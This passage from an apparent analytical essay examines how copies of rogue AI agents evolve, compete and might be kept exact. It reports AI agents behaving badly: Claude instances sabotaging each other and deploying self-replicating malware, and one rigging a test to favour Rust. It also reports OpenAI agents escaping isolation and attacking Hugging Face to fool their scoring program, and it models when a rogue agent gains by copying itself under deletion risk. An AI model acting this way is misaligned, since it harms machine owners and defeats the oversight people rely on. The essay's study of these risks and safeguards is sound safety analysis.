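
The fast but sterile mutant that killed off an earlier population succeeded because Hintze used a different rule in that run, choosing parents in proportion to 1/C. C measures the resources used in training, which were tiny for a mutant that hardly trained its model. No one would choose parents by speed on a real network, so a sterile agent's line would end with its broken copies. Those copies could still do some harm to working relatives by taking up machines, just as broken offspring took up places in Hintze's population.

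### What selection keeps and what it loses

An AI agent contains much more than what it needs to copy itself. To see what happens to this extra content, Hintze followed three lineages in which a single offspring replaced its parent in each generation.

| What the genome carried | What he selected for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A short story of 2,141 characters | Accurate and cheap copying | Copying became over 20,000 times cheaper; the story shrank to 1,282 characters |
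| 100 questions with answers | Accurate and cheap copying | No improvement; 26 lines mutated and the model answered 84 questions |
| 64 letters that control a player in a simple game | Score in the game | A perfect score after 107 steps |

In the game, blocks fall towards a player, which can move left, right or stay still and must catch small blocks and avoid large ones. The player has a blind spot in the middle, so it can't always tell them apart from a single view and has to remember what it saw. A random set of letters handles about 47 per cent of the blocks correctly, and the best possible set without memory handles 77.5 per cent. The lineage passed 77.5 per cent within eight steps and reached 100 per cent after 75 minutes on one GPU.

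It improved so quickly because Hintze had written the trainer to change about four of those 64 letters in each offspring and copy the rest as accurately as it could. Meanwhile, parts of the genome that did not affect the score got worse. At step 2, a mutation doubled the resources needed for copying. At step 97, the code that varied the letters was damaged and could no longer produce three of the twelve letters the game uses.

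Hintze's rule is that selected traits adapt and the rest drift. In the lineage with the story, fitness was A²/C, where A is the share of offspring that could reproduce and C is again the cost. Raising A from 0.9 to 1 improves fitness by 23 per cent, but halving C doubles it, so selection mainly favoured lower C. The model eventually lost its attention layer, the part that lets a language model relate each word to the ones before it. It no longer needed one, because reciting a fixed text takes only a table of which character goes in which position.

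Selection for copying can ruin the abilities a model was built to have, even if nothing selects against them directly. Suppose somebody builds an agent to maintain a company's servers, and it begins to spread by breaking into other machines. Its descendants would keep whatever helps them break in, install copies and pay for hardware. Instructions for maintaining the servers would survive only by luck or if they were useful for something else.

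This is a weaker result than the selfishness Hendrycks describes, because an agent can lose a useful task without becoming aggressive or deceptive. It may also apply differently to text-defined agents. They can lose instructions in this way, but much of their ability comes from a company's model, which their evolution doesn't change.

### Mutating the weights directly

Training a new model in every generation takes a lot of computation, and a real agent would more likely copy its weight file. In another set of experiments, Hintze therefore had offspring inherit the weights instead. The model writes out a program that loads the parent's weights, changes a few at random and saves the result as the offspring. An error in the program may spoil that offspring, but it affects later generations only if it damages the saved weights.

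The program also contained letters for playing the same block-catching game. The parent for each place in the next generation was chosen at random, and every extra block that a model handled correctly raised its chance of being chosen by 20 per cent. The ancestor had 10,761 weights and handled half of the 80 test blocks correctly. Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 models at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations.

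| Chance of changing each weight | Average weights changed per copy | Average score at the end | Best population's score | Populations that died out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 | 57% | 65% | 75 |
| 3 in 100,000 | 0.32 | 59% | 73% | 12 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.11 | 60% | 77% | None reported |
| 3 in a million | 0.03 | 57% | 68% | None reported |

The scores rose a little, then levelled off. At the highest rate, most populations suffered a mutational meltdown, and half of those that died out had done so by about generation 1,300. Even at the lowest rate, the share of models able to reproduce fell from about 90 to 75 per cent.

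The problem was that one random process altered both the game-playing letters and the copying code. The copying code took up 1,430 of the program's 2,030 characters, so a weight change that altered the program usually altered that code. In the earlier lineage that reached a perfect score, most of the variation affected only the letters.

Twelve of the 100 populations at the highest rate escaped by switching mutation off. All 12 arrived independently at the same edit, with nearly all of their working models writing the characters "#0" in the line that alters the weights. In Python, everything after # is a comment, so the program copied the weights without changing them. If a tenth of an ordinary model's offspring are broken, a model that makes only exact copies starts with an 11 per cent advantage, and it can take over even though its descendants will never play the game better. In Avida,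 too, programs that couldn't mutate drove out ones that could.

Hintze then tried to prevent this by giving every exact copy a fitness of zero. All 80 populations in that test died out.

### Teaching a child from its parent's answers

The models in these experiments are far too small to hold a conversation, so Hintze ran a more realistic test with Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters that its developers had trained on about 36 trillion tokens (pieces of words). He fine-tuned it to write a genome of 14,258 characters. The genome makes the parent produce a large amount of text, then trains a new model, starting from random weights, to match the parent's probabilities for every next token. The training also includes the genome at regular intervals.

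To compare child and parent, Hintze averaged the following measure over seven standard tests:

recovery = (child's score − chance)/(parent's score − chance)

After 2 billion tokens, recovery was 0.36. If the parent scored 65 per cent on a test where guessing gets 25, a child with that recovery would score about 39. Recovery varied by test. The child kept 78 per cent of its parent's margin over guessing on science questions that come with a helpful paragraph, but only 12 per cent on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to.

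It copied the genome much better than it copied the knowledge. Of 16 offspring genomes, 11 were exact copies and 13 would have worked. That is about one error (or burst of errors) per 38,000 characters, a seventh of the rate in the simplest ancestor, even though the genome is eight times as long. A lineage like this could keep passing on its copying instructions while becoming less capable of anything else. If each generation kept only 36 per cent of the previous one's margin, the third would have less than 5 per cent of the original's.

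Hintze trained only one grandchild, on 100 million tokens, rather than running such a lineage. None of the grandchild's offspring worked. A child trained on the same small amount had also failed, so the likely cause is too little training rather than a flaw inherited from the parent.

More training would help, but it isn't clear how much. The best-fitting curve levels off at a recovery of about 0.41, but a straight line that keeps rising fits the data about as well. Hintze estimates that 10 billion tokens would give a child about two-thirds of its parent's knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with a ceiling of 0.41 unless he means a different measure.

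Training the child on 2 billion tokens took about two days on an H200, a data-centre GPU, which would cost $100 to $200 to rent, or three days on a high-end gaming card. Training 100 children on 10 billion tokens each would take one gaming card about four and a half years. Criminals with thousands of GPUs could do it faster, but they could also copy the weight file instead of training new models.

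### Copying the weights and training the copy

Hintze concludes that evolution in these replicators may limit itself. Accurate copiers leave more working offspring. Unlike any known organism, a language model can reduce its mutation rate to zero, and a lineage that does so stops evolving.

His evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Only 12 of the 400 populations switched mutation off, all at the highest mutation rate, where 75 others died out. The environment also never changed, so lineages that stopped mutating never had to adapt. On a network, defenders who learn to recognise an agent could wipe out a lineage of identical copies all at once, while one that was still mutating might leave survivors.

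A more basic limitation is that real agents have no reason to alter their weights at random. An agent that copies its weight file exactly is frozen in Hintze's sense from the start. Whether its lineage evolves depends on what else it passes on, and Hintze describes an important possibility he did not test. An agent could copy its weights, fine-tune the copy on a collection of documents, and pass on both the copy and the documents. Its descendants would add and remove documents before training their own copies.

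This would avoid the main problems in his experiments. The copy begins with everything its parent knows, so nobody has to teach it from scratch. The variation is in the documents, where mistakes rarely break the copying program. One round of fine-tuning can also cost far less than days of teaching. In the informal study of the "awakened" AI character, 50 sample conversations were enough to move much of the character into a fresh copy of GPT-4o.

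Hintze lists several systems that do part of this. Some language models write their own fine-tuning data, and some researchers have bred populations of models by merging and mutating their weights. As far as he knows, nobody has built a system in which models inherit a collection of documents, alter it and compete on the results.

He calls this route "Lamarckian self-modification", after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives. Lin and colleagues call the same process in self-modifying agents "Lamarckian propagation", and they worry that copies would inherit the weaknesses an agent has acquired along with its skills. They also describe a "capability ratchet", in which a dangerous tool that proves useful stays in every later version because no version has a reason to remove it.

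Hintze thinks such a lineage would fall outside Darwinian evolution and so would not count as alive under the definition he uses. That may be right as a matter of definition, but it wouldn't make the lineage safer. The Price equation applies to acquired changes as well as random ones. If an agent learns a better way of finding machines and its copies inherit it, those copies will become more common, just as they would if the improvement had come from a random copying error.

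Lamarckian inheritance also weakens the selection pressure to stop changing. Switching mutation off helped agents in Hintze's populations because random changes to the weights so often broke the copying program. An agent that tests its changes first avoids most of that harm.

This route could still fail, because fine-tuning a model on one subject can make it worse at others, and these losses could build up over many generations. A lineage could avoid this by training every copy from the original weights and passing on only the documents. The documents would then be the lineage's genome, and each generation would use them to rebuild its weights.

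## When flawed copies become rivals of the original

Copies can differ greatly without interfering with each other, for instance if they rent their own machines and do unrelated work. They become rivals only if they need something they cannot both have, a difference between them leads one to want or get more of it, and one can take it from the other.

Copies may compete over passwords and security weaknesses as well as machines and money. Any number of copies can use the same password or weakness, but each use makes it more likely that somebody will notice and change the password or fix the weakness. A careless copy can therefore cause a careful one to lose access.

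A flawed copy can differ from the original in how fast it spreads or in its goals. A copy that has the same goals but spreads faster takes machines the original would otherwise have had. A copy that earns money for a different account has a reason to take those machines even if it spreads no faster.

Once the original agents hold every machine within reach, a variant that copies itself faster can spread only by evicting them, as rival botnets did to each other, or by taking over machines that become free, such as those defenders wipe. If defenders wipe 50 of 1,000 machines each day and agents take them over again, the faster variant will take a larger share of the 50 than it holds of the 1,000. An incomplete clean-up can therefore help a variant replace the original.

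### How fast a better copier takes over

Suppose each original leaves w working copies per generation on average, and each mutant leaves w·eᵃ. Here a measures the mutant's advantage. At a = 0.05 it leaves about 5 per cent more copies than an original, and at a = 0.5 about 65 per cent more. The ratio of mutants (M) to originals (O) grows by a factor of eᵃ in each generation, so after t generations:

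M(t)/O(t) = (M(0)/O(0)) · e^(at)

Since w cancels out, the formula holds whether the whole population is growing, shrinking or stable. It counts only copies that can copy themselves, so the fast but sterile mutant in Hintze's experiments had no advantage in this sense.

If one copy in 1,000 is a mutant, the ratio of mutants to originals starts at 1/999, and mutants make up half the population when e^(at) reaches 999. That takes ln 999/a, or 6.9/a, generations, which is about 138 at a = 0.05 and about 14 at a = 0.5. Starting with one mutant among a million copies instead of 1,000 only doubles the time.

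But a lone mutant may not survive its first few generations. Somebody may wipe its machine before it has copied itself, or its copies may fail to start. Suppose the population is full, so that an original leaves one successor on average (counting the agent itself, if it is still running), and the actual number varies at random in what statisticians call a Poisson distribution. A mutant then leaves m = eᵃ successors on average, and the chance P that its lineage lasts satisfies:

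P = 1 − e^(−mP)

The term e^(−mP) is the chance that none of its successors founds a lasting lineage.

| Advantage a | Extra copies per generation | Generations from 1 in 1,000 to half | Chance that a lone mutant's lineage lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 691 | 2% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 138 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 22% | 35 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 14 | 67% |

At a = 0.05, accidents eliminate about 90 per cent of mutants, but only about 18 per cent in a population that is still doubling every generation.

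Most of this risk disappears when many agents acquire the same change at once, as can happen through quantization. If 100 of 1,000 agents do, accidents are very unlikely to eliminate all 100, and at a = 0.05 they would make up half the population after 44 generations instead of 138.

How long this takes depends on how quickly machines pass from one agent to another. Palisade's chain of copies took 54 minutes per generation, and at that rate 138 generations last about five days. That would require agents to evict each other as quickly as Palisade's agents took over poorly defended machines. If agents have to wait for defenders to wipe machines, and defenders wipe 50 in every 1,000 each day, a machine passes to a new agent every 20 days on average, and 138 generations last seven and a half years. The defenders would probably have changed their methods long before then, and the mutant might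 have lost its advantage.

### Three instances of one model on one server

Agents can become rivals without any change to their weights. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes an experiment in which instances of the same model sabotaged each other because they had different instructions.

In each episode, the researchers started three instances of one Claude model, each on its own virtual machine. They told each instance to rewrite a program on a fourth machine in a different language. The languages were Rust, Go and TypeScript, according to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*. The instructions were incompatible, and none of the agents knew at first that the others existed. The researchers watched each group for four hours and ran 120 episodes per model.

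Every model tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents disabled each other's accounts, ran programs that repeatedly shut down each other's work, and disguised some of their code as harmless or as another agent's. Anthropic describes some of this code as self-replicating malware.

The researchers sorted the outcomes into four groups. An agent could win by force, locking the others out. All but one agent could give up, or all of them could agree to a truce. The remaining episodes ended without a resolution.

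The outcome depended heavily on the model:

- Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and each of these models left dozens of conflicts unresolved.
- Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.
- Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its episodes, or about 118 out of 120.

The last figure understates Mythos 5's use of force, because in some episodes with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent won by force and then reversed its actions. Anthropic concludes that more capable models do not necessarily coordinate better and can use force sooner.

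In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents held a tournament to see which language produced the fastest program. The Rust agent looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. When it won, the other two agents accepted the result and abandoned what their users had asked for.

The agents in each episode had the same weights, and a difference in the name of a programming language was enough to bring them into conflict. For an agent defined by text, changing that name would be a very small edit. The other conditions for rivalry were also present, because the agents shared one server and each had enough control over it to shut the others out.

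The researchers created the conflict, however, and a lineage of copies might rarely produce instructions that clash so directly. The truces also may not carry over to rogue agents. In many successful episodes, the agents cleaned up their sabotage, explained the conflict and asked a human to intervene. Rogue agents have no common employer to ask, although the tournaments suggest that some agents could settle a dispute among themselves.

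### Seven hundred agents in one attack

A month earlier, a much larger group of agents had cooperated. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. It meant to isolate the agents, but some found a way to leave each other messages through software for downloading program packages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used this method to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, the company that runs the public library of models.

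About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on one OpenAI research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had started all of them, so they had not copied themselves. But they were a large population with nearly identical weights, and nobody had told them to work together.

Many of the agents had exercises that were impossible to solve as intended, so they looked for a general way to fool the program that scored them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how that program worked. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack. According to this classification, 97 were interested in the scoring program and 21 wanted to help other agents or the group.

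Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own exercise but give the others useful information. One agent with a large budget left was at first reluctant to end its run for the group's sake, but then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." METR noticed no agents that used the others' work without contributing.

In one case, an agent passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same exercise and a much larger budget. The newcomer took over the research and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. The handoff resembles a parent agent passing its memory to a copy, and the two agents worked together instead of competing.

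METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and it warns that these readers may have exaggerated how well the group coordinated. Agents in the group set up rules for pausing work and vetoing proposals, but others sometimes ignored them. One agent complained that somebody had overwritten its files. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

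### Why one group fought and the other cooperated

The two groups differed in several ways that could explain their behaviour.

| | Anthropic's experiment | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Three instances of one model | About 1,200, nearly all running one model |
| Goals | Incompatible versions of the same program | A passing score for each agent |
| Effect of one agent's success | The others fail | The others can use the same trick |
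| How the agents met | By interfering with each other's work | Through messages offering or asking for help |
| Cost of helping | Giving up the assigned task | Often small, because the task was already hopeless |

The most important difference is probably how one agent's success affects the others. A way to fool the scoring program would have been just as useful to the hundredth agent as to the first. When agents in the Hugging Face incident did conflict, it was sometimes over files that only one of them could control at a time.

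How agents treat each other may depend as much on the model as on the circumstances. Anthropic's results varied widely between models in the same experiment, and a researcher told METR that OpenAI's agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. Nobody has tested OpenAI's research model on Anthropic's contested server, so it is hard to separate the effect of the model from that of the circumstances.

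Copies of a rogue agent could share advice on finding machines or passing identity checks without giving up much, but they could not all occupy the same machine. They might therefore cooperate while machines were plentiful and turn against each other once machines became scarce.

### Would copies want the same things?

Whether copies with the same goals cooperate depends on whether those goals are about the world or about the agent itself. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, illustrates this with an AI that makes paper clips. If it wants as many paper clips as possible to exist, an exact copy is an ally, because a clip made by either one counts toward both their goals. But if it wants to make as many clips as possible itself, the copy competes with it for steel.

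This kind of rivalry can also arise between perfect copies, and perfect copying may even cause it. The instruction "keep yourself running" has the same wording in every copy but refers to a different agent in each. If only one machine is left for two copies, each has a reason to take it. If the instruction were "earn money for this account", either copy could give up the machine to the other if the other would use it better.

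Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, expects AI systems to have goals about themselves by default. Training usually rewards a system for what it does, because a reward for every paper clip made by anyone in the world would teach it very little. But rewarding a system for its own actions doesn't determine which goal it learns. If it is the only clip-maker in its training environment, the goals "make clips exist" and "make clips myself" lead to the same behaviour and earn the same reward.

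The Hugging Face incident is some evidence against purely self-centred goals. Each agent had its own exercise, yet many helped others with theirs. But METR also reports that the agents tended to prefer work that would help with their own exercise, and that those that sacrificed a run often believed it had already failed.

Even if all the copies begin with a shared goal, selection may not preserve it. Suppose every copy gives up its machine when another can use it better. Then an error changes one copy's instructions, and it stops giving up machines but still receives them from the rest. Its descendants will tend to become more common. Cheaters in Tierra spread among cooperating programs in a similar way. The other copies could stop this by refusing to help those that don't help in return, but they would have to be able to recognise them.

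### Cooperation between near-identical agents

Copies might also cooperate because they think alike. Salib suggests that an AI could partly infer the plans of an exact copy, or that the two could show each other their code.

Game theorists usually use the prisoner's dilemma to illustrate why cooperating is difficult. Suppose two agents use the same network, and each can either stay quiet or grab as many machines as possible. If both stay quiet, each gets 3 points. If both grab, the defenders notice and each gets 1. If only one grabs, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other agent does, grabbing earns more, so two self-interested agents will both grab and end up with 1 point each instead of 3.

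Exact copies in identical situations would make the same choice, so they would get either 3 points each or 1 point each. A copy that reasons this way may stay quiet. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because neither agent's choice causes the other's.

A flawed copy will not always choose as the original does. If the two make the same choice with probability p, an agent that reasons this way expects 3p points from staying quiet and p + 5(1 − p) from grabbing. Staying quiet is better when p is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. With these payoffs, copies could differ quite a lot and still have a reason to cooperate, if each could judge how similar they were.

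In Anthropic's tests, agents built on the same model often made the same choices, but the choices were not always cooperative. When 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same time, 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to each other settled on the same strategy and then all defected at once, so they all lost points.

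In another test, the researchers told three to eight agents to maximise their own profits in a market. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices by reading the public listings. Thinking alike therefore makes copies predictable to each other, but whether they become allies depends on which strategy they all choose.

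### Would an agent foresee disloyal copies?

An agent that understood these risks might decide not to make copies. In a paper first posted in May 2023, Salib disputes the common assumption that any AI able to improve itself would do so. The paper is mainly about self-improvement, but much of its argument also applies to copying.

He points out that an AI that builds a more capable AI has the same problem as people who build AI. The new system may pursue different goals and be better at achieving them. Giving it the same training reward does not solve this, because systems often learn to pursue something that only coincided with the reward in training. He cites an AI that learned to open chests with keys in an environment where keys were scarce. When it was moved to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the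 keys were useless.

Suppose an AI trained to make paper clips has learned to value bending metal instead. It trains a better successor with the same reward, and the successor discovers that casting clips is faster and comes to value casting. The successor makes more clips, but the original regards it as a failure that will use up the metal. Each has a reason to disable the other.

Salib argues that whether an AI would act on this danger depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities. He thinks recognizing the danger is easiest, improving itself is harder, and making a successor share its goals is hardest. An AI that acquired the abilities in this order would hold off on improving itself until it could make a successor share its goals. He therefore predicts that AI progress would pause at roughly human level if the decision were up to the AIs, although people could still continue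 without them.

The argument is weaker for copies than for improved successors, because an exact copy of the weights has the same learned preferences as the original and is no more capable. Salib worries that exact copies may want things for themselves, and that large groups can behave in ways no member intended. His main argument applies more directly to an agent that distils or retrains its model, or switches to a different one. A careful agent would avoid those methods when it could copy its files unchanged.

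*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the opposing view that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. It adds that people may not like the changes AIs want. An AI could also start with safer improvements, such as faster hardware, but Salib argues in his paper that even a large increase in speed might change what an AI wants.

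For a rogue agent, the decision also depends on how much danger it is already in. Suppose it wants to keep earning money for some account, and defenders have a 50 per cent chance of deleting it this month. It can make one copy that faces the same risk independently. If the copy is loyal, the chance that at least one of them survives is 75 per cent. If the copy is disloyal, suppose it halves the original's chance of surviving to 25 per cent. With a probability L that the copy is loyal, the goal survives with probability:

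0.75L + 0.25(1 − L) = 0.25 + 0.5L

This exceeds 50 per cent whenever L is above 0.5, so the agent should make the copy if the copy is more likely than not to be loyal. An agent with only a 2 per cent chance of deletion would have much more to lose and, under the same assumptions, should make the copy only if it is at least 96 per cent sure the copy will be loyal. Defenders who put more pressure on a rogue agent may therefore make it more willing to risk flawed copies.

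An agent that cared only about its own survival would gain little from copies unless they helped it, and might never make any. It would then have no descendants, so even if Salib's argument convinced most agents, the population would come from those it did not convince. An agent that follows an instruction to spread, as Palisade's copies did, need not weigh the risks.

There is limited evidence on whether agents can predict what their own altered copies will do. Anthropic attributes the worst sabotage in its experiment to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failing to consider the other agents' goals. An agent that cannot work out why another is undoing its work seems unlikely to predict how its altered copies will behave. Newer models handled the conflict better, so they might also be better at foreseeing a disloyal copy, but nobody has tested that directly.

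### A scenario with competing rogue agents

The *Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) describes how a population of rogue agents might develop. It is an alternative version of *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress. In Ånestrand's version, the first rogue AIs appear in mid-2026, after a company releases a capable model for anyone to download, and about 100,000 instances are running by November.

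The agents' goals mostly come from the people who launch them. In Ånestrand's scenario, 70 per cent try to earn money, 20 per cent engage in cyberwarfare, 3 per cent try to cause destruction and 7 per cent have other goals. The first group is so large partly because its members can pay for more copies of themselves. A few agents retrain themselves to get around their ethical limits and accidentally become harmful, which is the scenario's clearest example of a flawed copy.

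The largest change comes from outside the population, when criminals begin selling access to a stronger model, Agent-2, in early 2027. Agent-2 replaces most of the existing rogue AIs as the rogue population grows to about a million. Ånestrand's summary does not make clear whether the old agents adopt the new model or lose their machines to newcomers. If a text-defined agent adopted Agent-2, its instructions and memory would survive, but if it lost its machines to newcomers, its lineage would end.

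None of this is evidence that rogue agents will compete. Ånestrand supports the scenario with his own forecasts, but the population figures and the mix of goals are estimates. The scenario is useful mainly because it suggests that copying errors might matter less than new models and new owners. For example, a lineage that improves by 5 per cent a generation could lose to a model that somebody else spent a year training.

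### Would rivalry among rogue agents help people?

Rivalry could help by preventing rogue agents from combining their efforts. METR judged that the agents on the message board reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a long time. Seven hundred agents that distrusted each other would have been less likely to share stolen passwords or volunteer for risky experiments. Rivals might also expose each other to defenders or reduce each other's numbers, as the predators did to the prey in Forgan's model of space probes.

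Even if fighting reduced the number of agents, it might not reduce the damage, because they would be fighting on other people's machines. If two agents keep shutting each other down on a hospital's server, the hospital may lose its service whichever one wins. Agents could also disrupt a system without being hostile. In another of Anthropic's tests, agents sharing a system of limited capacity checked it so often that one run produced 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted only 117.

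Competition would also favour agents that hide well, seize machines quickly and are hard to remove, and those abilities work against defenders too. An agent that fixed a security weakness to keep rivals out might leave the machine safer from other intruders, but its owner would still have to remove the agent. Several competing lineages would be harder to eliminate than one lineage of identical copies.

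Whether rivalry does more good than harm probably depends on which danger is greater. If the main concern is one group of agents becoming powerful enough to overwhelm human defences, divisions within it help. For a company trying to keep its servers running, two rival agents are likely to be worse than one. Rivalry would be a poor safeguard in either case, because nobody would control when it ended, and the Mythos 5 agents in Anthropic's experiment usually made peace within two hours.

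## Ways to keep copies exact, and whom exact copying helps

An agent trying to avoid disloyal copies and an engineer trying to keep a machine as designed both need copies that don't drift. Checking each copy against its parent is not enough. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a scheme by the researcher Luksha that measures how far a machine differs from its immediate parent and, separately, from the first machine in its line. If a check against the parent allows ten changed words in an agent's 8,000 words of instructions, and each generation changes ten different words, every copy passes, but after 800 generations none of the original text is left.

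### Signatures and scrambled files

A checksum detects accidental damage, but an agent that edits its own files can calculate a new checksum to match. A digital signature can also reveal deliberate edits. The signer calculates a checksum of the files and combines it with a secret number, the private key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, but only the holder of the private key can make a valid one for altered files. If a developer signs an agent's weights, code and instructions together, even the hundredth copy can check itself against what the developer signed and detect flipped bits, rounding, retraining and edits.

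Something then has to act on the result of the check. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* suggests using a checksum as an activation key, so that a machine with the wrong checksum stops building, marks itself for disposal or destroys itself. A software agent that can edit its own code can delete the check. A hosting company could run the check instead and refuse unsigned agents, but a rogue agent would look for computers that accept them.

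The private key is another weak point, because any copy that has it can sign its own changes. If only the original has it, the other copies can't approve even useful repairs. A signature on a text-defined agent's files also doesn't cover the model, which a company can update.

The Foresight Institute proposed a harsher method in its 2000 guidelines for nanotechnology. A replicator that carries its own plans should encrypt them so that any copying error scrambles them completely. Altered copies would then fail, leaving no working variants for natural selection to act on. Counter mode, a common encryption method, wouldn't achieve this, because flipping one bit of the encrypted file flips only one bit of the decrypted file. Designers would need a method that mixes the whole file together.

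According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the physicist Freeman Dyson was most interested in encryption as a safeguard against hijacking, and he wondered whether cells had evolved something similar against viruses. Encryption might have stopped the parasites in Tierra from using their neighbours' copying routines.

Encryption does little to prevent deliberate changes. An agent has to decrypt its instructions to follow them, so it can edit the decrypted version, re-encrypt it and pass on a valid file.

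### Voting among copies

Copies of an agent can also compare their instruction files and replace any that differ from the majority. In Drexler's version, a single machine compares several stored copies of its own plans. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes a passage saying that von Neumann may have hoped to make a reliable self-reproducing machine out of redundant parts.

Let p be the chance that an agent's instructions have changed since the last vote. With five agents, the original version loses its majority if three or more have changed:

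P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If p is 5 per cent, P is about 0.12 per cent. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of agents, assuming that each successful vote restores the original version everywhere.

| Agents voting | Chance that the original loses its majority in one vote | Chance that this happens within 100 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no comparison) | 5% | 99% |
| 3 | 0.73% | 52% |
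| 5 | 0.12% | 11% |
| 7 | 0.02% | 2% |

These figures assume that agents change independently. But agents that shrink the same model with the same program all change in the same way, and a web page that they all read could put the same false note in every agent's memory. If such a common cause alters all the agents in one vote out of 100, the chance of failure stays above 1 per cent however many agents take part. For five agents, that is almost ten times the figure in the table.

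A variant that copies itself faster also gains votes faster. Once it makes up more than half of the population, voting will replace all other versions with it. Until then, voting suppresses good changes along with bad ones, since any improvement begins with a single agent.

### Reference copies and expiry dates

Errors cannot build up over generations if every new agent starts from a stored original. In the earlier example, a 1 per cent risk of losing the permission rule at each rewrite left only 37 per cent of lineages with it after 100 generations. If each new agent were instead a rewrite of the stored original, 99 per cent would have the rule in any generation. But a mistake in the original reaches every new agent, and defenders who find the original can delete it. The original also lacks anything the agents have learned since it was stored.

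Limiting the number of generations limits how far copying errors can accumulate. If each agent makes three copies and the line stops after five generations, the original has 363 descendants, none more than five copies away from it. But a copying error could remove the limit itself, a weakness that Sagan and Newman's argument also raised for space probes. If the limit is a number in the agent's own files and one copy in 1,000 loses it, there is a 30 per cent chance that at least one of the 363 will lose it and be able to keep reproducing. Biologists have also tried built-in limits. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports that "terminator" technology, meant to stop genetically modified crops from spreading their genes to nearby fields, had only limited success.

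A limit works better if it is outside the copy. The same book quotes the rules of a televised robot-fighting contest, which require a robot's motors and weapons to lose power within one second of its remote control ceasing to transmit. An access key that expires every day unless a person renews it would limit an agent in a similar way. No copying error can extend the key, because the company's server determines whether it is valid. But an agent that runs its own weights on a machine it controls doesn't need the key to keep running.

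### Merkle's broadcast architecture

According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle had designed tiny replicators that carry no plans by the end of 1992. One large computer would hold the plans and broadcast commands as simple as "move your arm one nanometer to the left". Merkle called the replicators "gutless wonders" because they could barely receive and interpret such a command.

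In von Neumann's terms, each machine has the builder A but no description of itself. The machines copy no plans when they replicate, so a copying error cannot alter the plans. Whoever controls the transmitter that sends their instructions can switch it off to stop every machine. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* calls the design "inherently safe" for this reason and compares it to a living cell, in which the nucleus sends chemical messages to as many as ten million ribosomes.

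Machines could still pass some defects to one another even if the broadcast plans were correct. The book quotes Chris Phoenix's example of a robot arm with a construction error that makes it build other arms with the same error. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compared such defects to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold without any change in DNA.

In software, the nearest equivalent is an agent whose model runs on a company's servers. The company can change or cut off the model for every copy at once. But an ordinary computer can store what it receives, so an agent could save its instructions and keep using them after the broadcast stops. An agent defined by text can also switch to another company's model.

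Agents also work from much more abstract commands, such as "keep this server running." *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* predicts that replicators will be safer when their commands are less abstract. An agent that needed a central command for every keystroke would be easy to control, but the central computer would be doing nearly all the work.

### Memory that has to change

Memory causes the most trouble for all of these methods. An agent on a long task has to write notes as it works, so its developer cannot sign them in advance. The developer could sign everything else and leave the notes unsigned, but a language model reads its instructions and its notes together. A note such as "the permission rule doesn't apply on this server" can have the same effect as editing the instructions, even though the signed file is unchanged.

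A copy could start with a blank memory, which would stop such notes from spreading but would also discard what the parent had learned. Or a person could approve each note before a copy inherits it, which is practical for a few copies but not for thousands.

Reminding an agent of its rules seems to help only a little. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, examined "misevolution", in which agents pick up unsafe shortcuts as they accumulate memories, or create and reuse unsafe tools. Safety reminders and restrictions in the prompt gave only superficial protection.

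Designers of nanomachines expected this problem. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* warned in 2004 that a replicator becomes less safe as it learns from more sources and passes a more versatile memory to its offspring. It also recommended that different kinds of replicators be prevented from exchanging inherited information. Much of the usefulness of AI agents comes from these abilities.

### The Foresight Guidelines

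The Foresight Institute's guidelines grew out of a 1999 workshop in California whose participants included Drexler and Merkle. The guidelines were modeled on the rules that biologists had adopted for recombinant DNA about 25 years earlier. They state that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. They also discourage mutation outside sealed laboratories and evolution within self-replicating manufacturing systems.

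Besides encryption, broadcast control and termination dates, the guidelines recommend several safeguards that have rough equivalents in software:

| Rule for nanomachines | Software equivalent | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
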